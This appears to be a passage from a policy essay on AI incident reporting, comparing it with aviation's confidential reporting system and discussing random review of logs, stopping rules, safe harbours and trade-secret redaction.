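The gap described earlier between system failures and harms to society at large does not appear to be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled risk types among each company's incidents, companies appeared to have warned in advance about 29% of the harms to society, compared with 1% in the real data. But disclosure is improving. The share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

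The study matches disclosures to incidents generously, counting a vague warning about inaccurate AI as disclosure of any incident of that type. The incidents come mainly from press coverage, and the study leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

Even so, the study gives a good reason not to define incidents by what the company stands to lose. A compulsory report can leave out a third party's injury just as a voluntary one can, so the definition has to mention people other than customers and investors.

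### How aviation's confidential reporting works

The usual model for voluntary reporting is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can send it an account of a mistake or a hazard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, gave the job of running the system to NASA, which has no such power. NASA's analysts read each report, phone the reporter if they need more, and return a dated slip as proof of filing. They then remove the names, add the account to a searchable database and warn the industry about urgent hazards. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, an average of over 40,000 a year.

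FAA rules bar the agency from using a report, or anything it learns from it, to punish the person who filed it. If the agency discovers the violation by other means, it may still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who filed within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no violation in the past five years.

If an airline pilot descends to the wrong altitude and reports it three days later, the FAA waives its penalty and the pilot keeps flying, even if radar data prove the violation. The waiver would not apply if the aircraft had hit another one, because it excludes accidents. It also excludes crimes and violations that reveal a lack of competence. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) also lists protection from civil liability, but the FAA's waiver covers only the agency's own penalties and would not stop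 an injured passenger from suing the airline.

### What carries over to AI

A reporting system for AI could copy NASA's role quite easily. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that does not regulate AI companies, could run an anonymised database. The exclusion for accidents also suits AI, because it encourages people to report near misses without excusing those who cause serious harm.

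Other features are harder to copy. Pilots mainly fear losing their licence, which the government can promise not to take away. Engineers at AI companies have no such licence but could lose their jobs, which a regulator's promise would not prevent. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Wei and Heim add that labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, barely exist in the AI industry.

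Aviation regulators can also use radar tracks and flight recorders. In a pilot deployment of an AI system, the operator's logs may be the only evidence. If a company could stop a regulator from using those logs by sending them to a confidential database, confidentiality would give the company more control of the record. A better rule would protect the employee's report but let investigators use the logs.

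The railways tried to copy aviation's reporting system and mostly failed. Like aviation's, their system is confidential and run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. AI developers, which compete intensely and seldom share technical details, seem more likely to behave like the railways than the airlines.

### Random samples and stopping rules

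Independent review works without the operator's goodwill, as long as the reviewer draws the sample from complete logs. In the earlier model, a company that can quietly fix a fault gains from reporting it only if pL exceeds C. If L is $400,000 and C is $150,000, p must be above 0.375. In the pilot with quiet customers p was 0.20, so the operator would not gain from reporting.

Now suppose an outside reviewer listens to a random 5% of the assistant's calls and recognises every mishandled one. For a fault that occurs once, the chance that either the reviewer or someone else finds it is

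1 − (0.80 × 0.95) = 0.24

For a fault that recurs in eleven calls, it is

1 − (0.80 × 0.95¹¹) ≈ 0.55

The operator now benefits from reporting a recurring fault, but not from reporting one that happens only once. Random review therefore works well for exposing software that keeps making the same mistake, but it is likely to miss a rare disaster. The reviewer could also listen to every call that mentions gas or smoke, but would still need the random sample to find dangers that nobody thought to list.

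A stopping rule needs a threshold, someone outside the sales team to count failures, and a set consequence when the threshold is reached. The rule in the earlier example sends emergencies back to human dispatchers after two misses in a month. With 300 emergency calls a month, an assistant that misses one in 1,000 would trigger the rule by chance in about 4% of months, while one that misses one in 100 would trigger it in about 80%. If the company chooses the threshold after the second miss, it can choose three and keep the assistant on emergency calls.

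California's proposed shutdown power differs from an advance stopping rule because officials would decide whether to use it after an emergency had begun. Utah's agreement with Doctronic set the number of patients in each phase but not the number of errors that would end a phase. There seems to be no published study of whether random review or advance stopping rules reduce failures in AI pilots, so the case for them rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

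### Too many reports

A regulator that requires reports of every incident may miss the important ones among them. NHTSA reduced its robotaxi reporting requirements partly for this reason. Gailmard and colleagues propose a hybrid system that would start by requiring the main developers to report a short list of severe events, and would accept voluntary reports of less severe ones from anyone. The FDA's reporting system for medical devices already combines mandatory and voluntary reports.

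A short list also has to be precise. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that exploited vague defect-reporting rules by denying that known problems were related to safety. They also cite a study of state laws that require companies to report data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

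The hybrid's weakness is that it leaves near-miss reporting voluntary, and most failures in a pilot are near misses. Monthly totals would help. An entry such as "Eleven mishandled gas calls out of 300 emergency calls" takes one line, would not overwhelm anyone, and gives the regulator the total needed to calculate a failure rate.

### Lawsuits and buried findings

Trout and colleagues argue that firms trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, so they withhold what their investigations find. They cite evidence from cyber insurance. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from better data, but McGregor's account of firms avoiding written records describes much the same behaviour.

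Gailmard and colleagues suggest a safe harbour that would spare companies punishment if they report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent. In the model, this lowers C. The pilot with quiet customers has a pL of $80,000, so the company would report if the safe harbour brought C below $80,000.

Blanket immunity would be a mistake because it would also remove the penalty for concealment, which would reduce L, and it could leave injured people without compensation. A better rule would reduce the penalty for companies that report a failure and keep the full penalty for those that hide one, as Kaplow and Shavell's analysis implies.

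Penalties don't always suppress reports. Wei and Heim cite a finding that identity-theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because firms became more careful. They also warn that systems for learning and for punishment need different designs, and recommend running them separately. No comparable study shows how a safe harbour would change what AI companies investigate.

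### Trade secrets

California exempts incident reports from public-records requests because a detailed report could help a rival or show an attacker where a system is weak. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information, so a landlord choosing a phone assistant could not use it to find out which products had failed.

SB 53's rules for the safety documents that developers publish are a better model. A company can redact trade secrets from these documents, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Under a similar rule for incident reports, a company like Tesla would have had to justify withholding entire crash narratives. It still makes sense to delay publishing security flaws until someone has fixed them.

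Secrecy can also remove a reason to fix safety problems. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after mine operators had to disclose safety records in financial filings, and that AI companies narrowed gaps in their systems' accuracy after an independent audit made those gaps public. Neither example involved incident reports from a paid AI pilot, and nobody has yet shown that publishing such reports makes a pilot safer.
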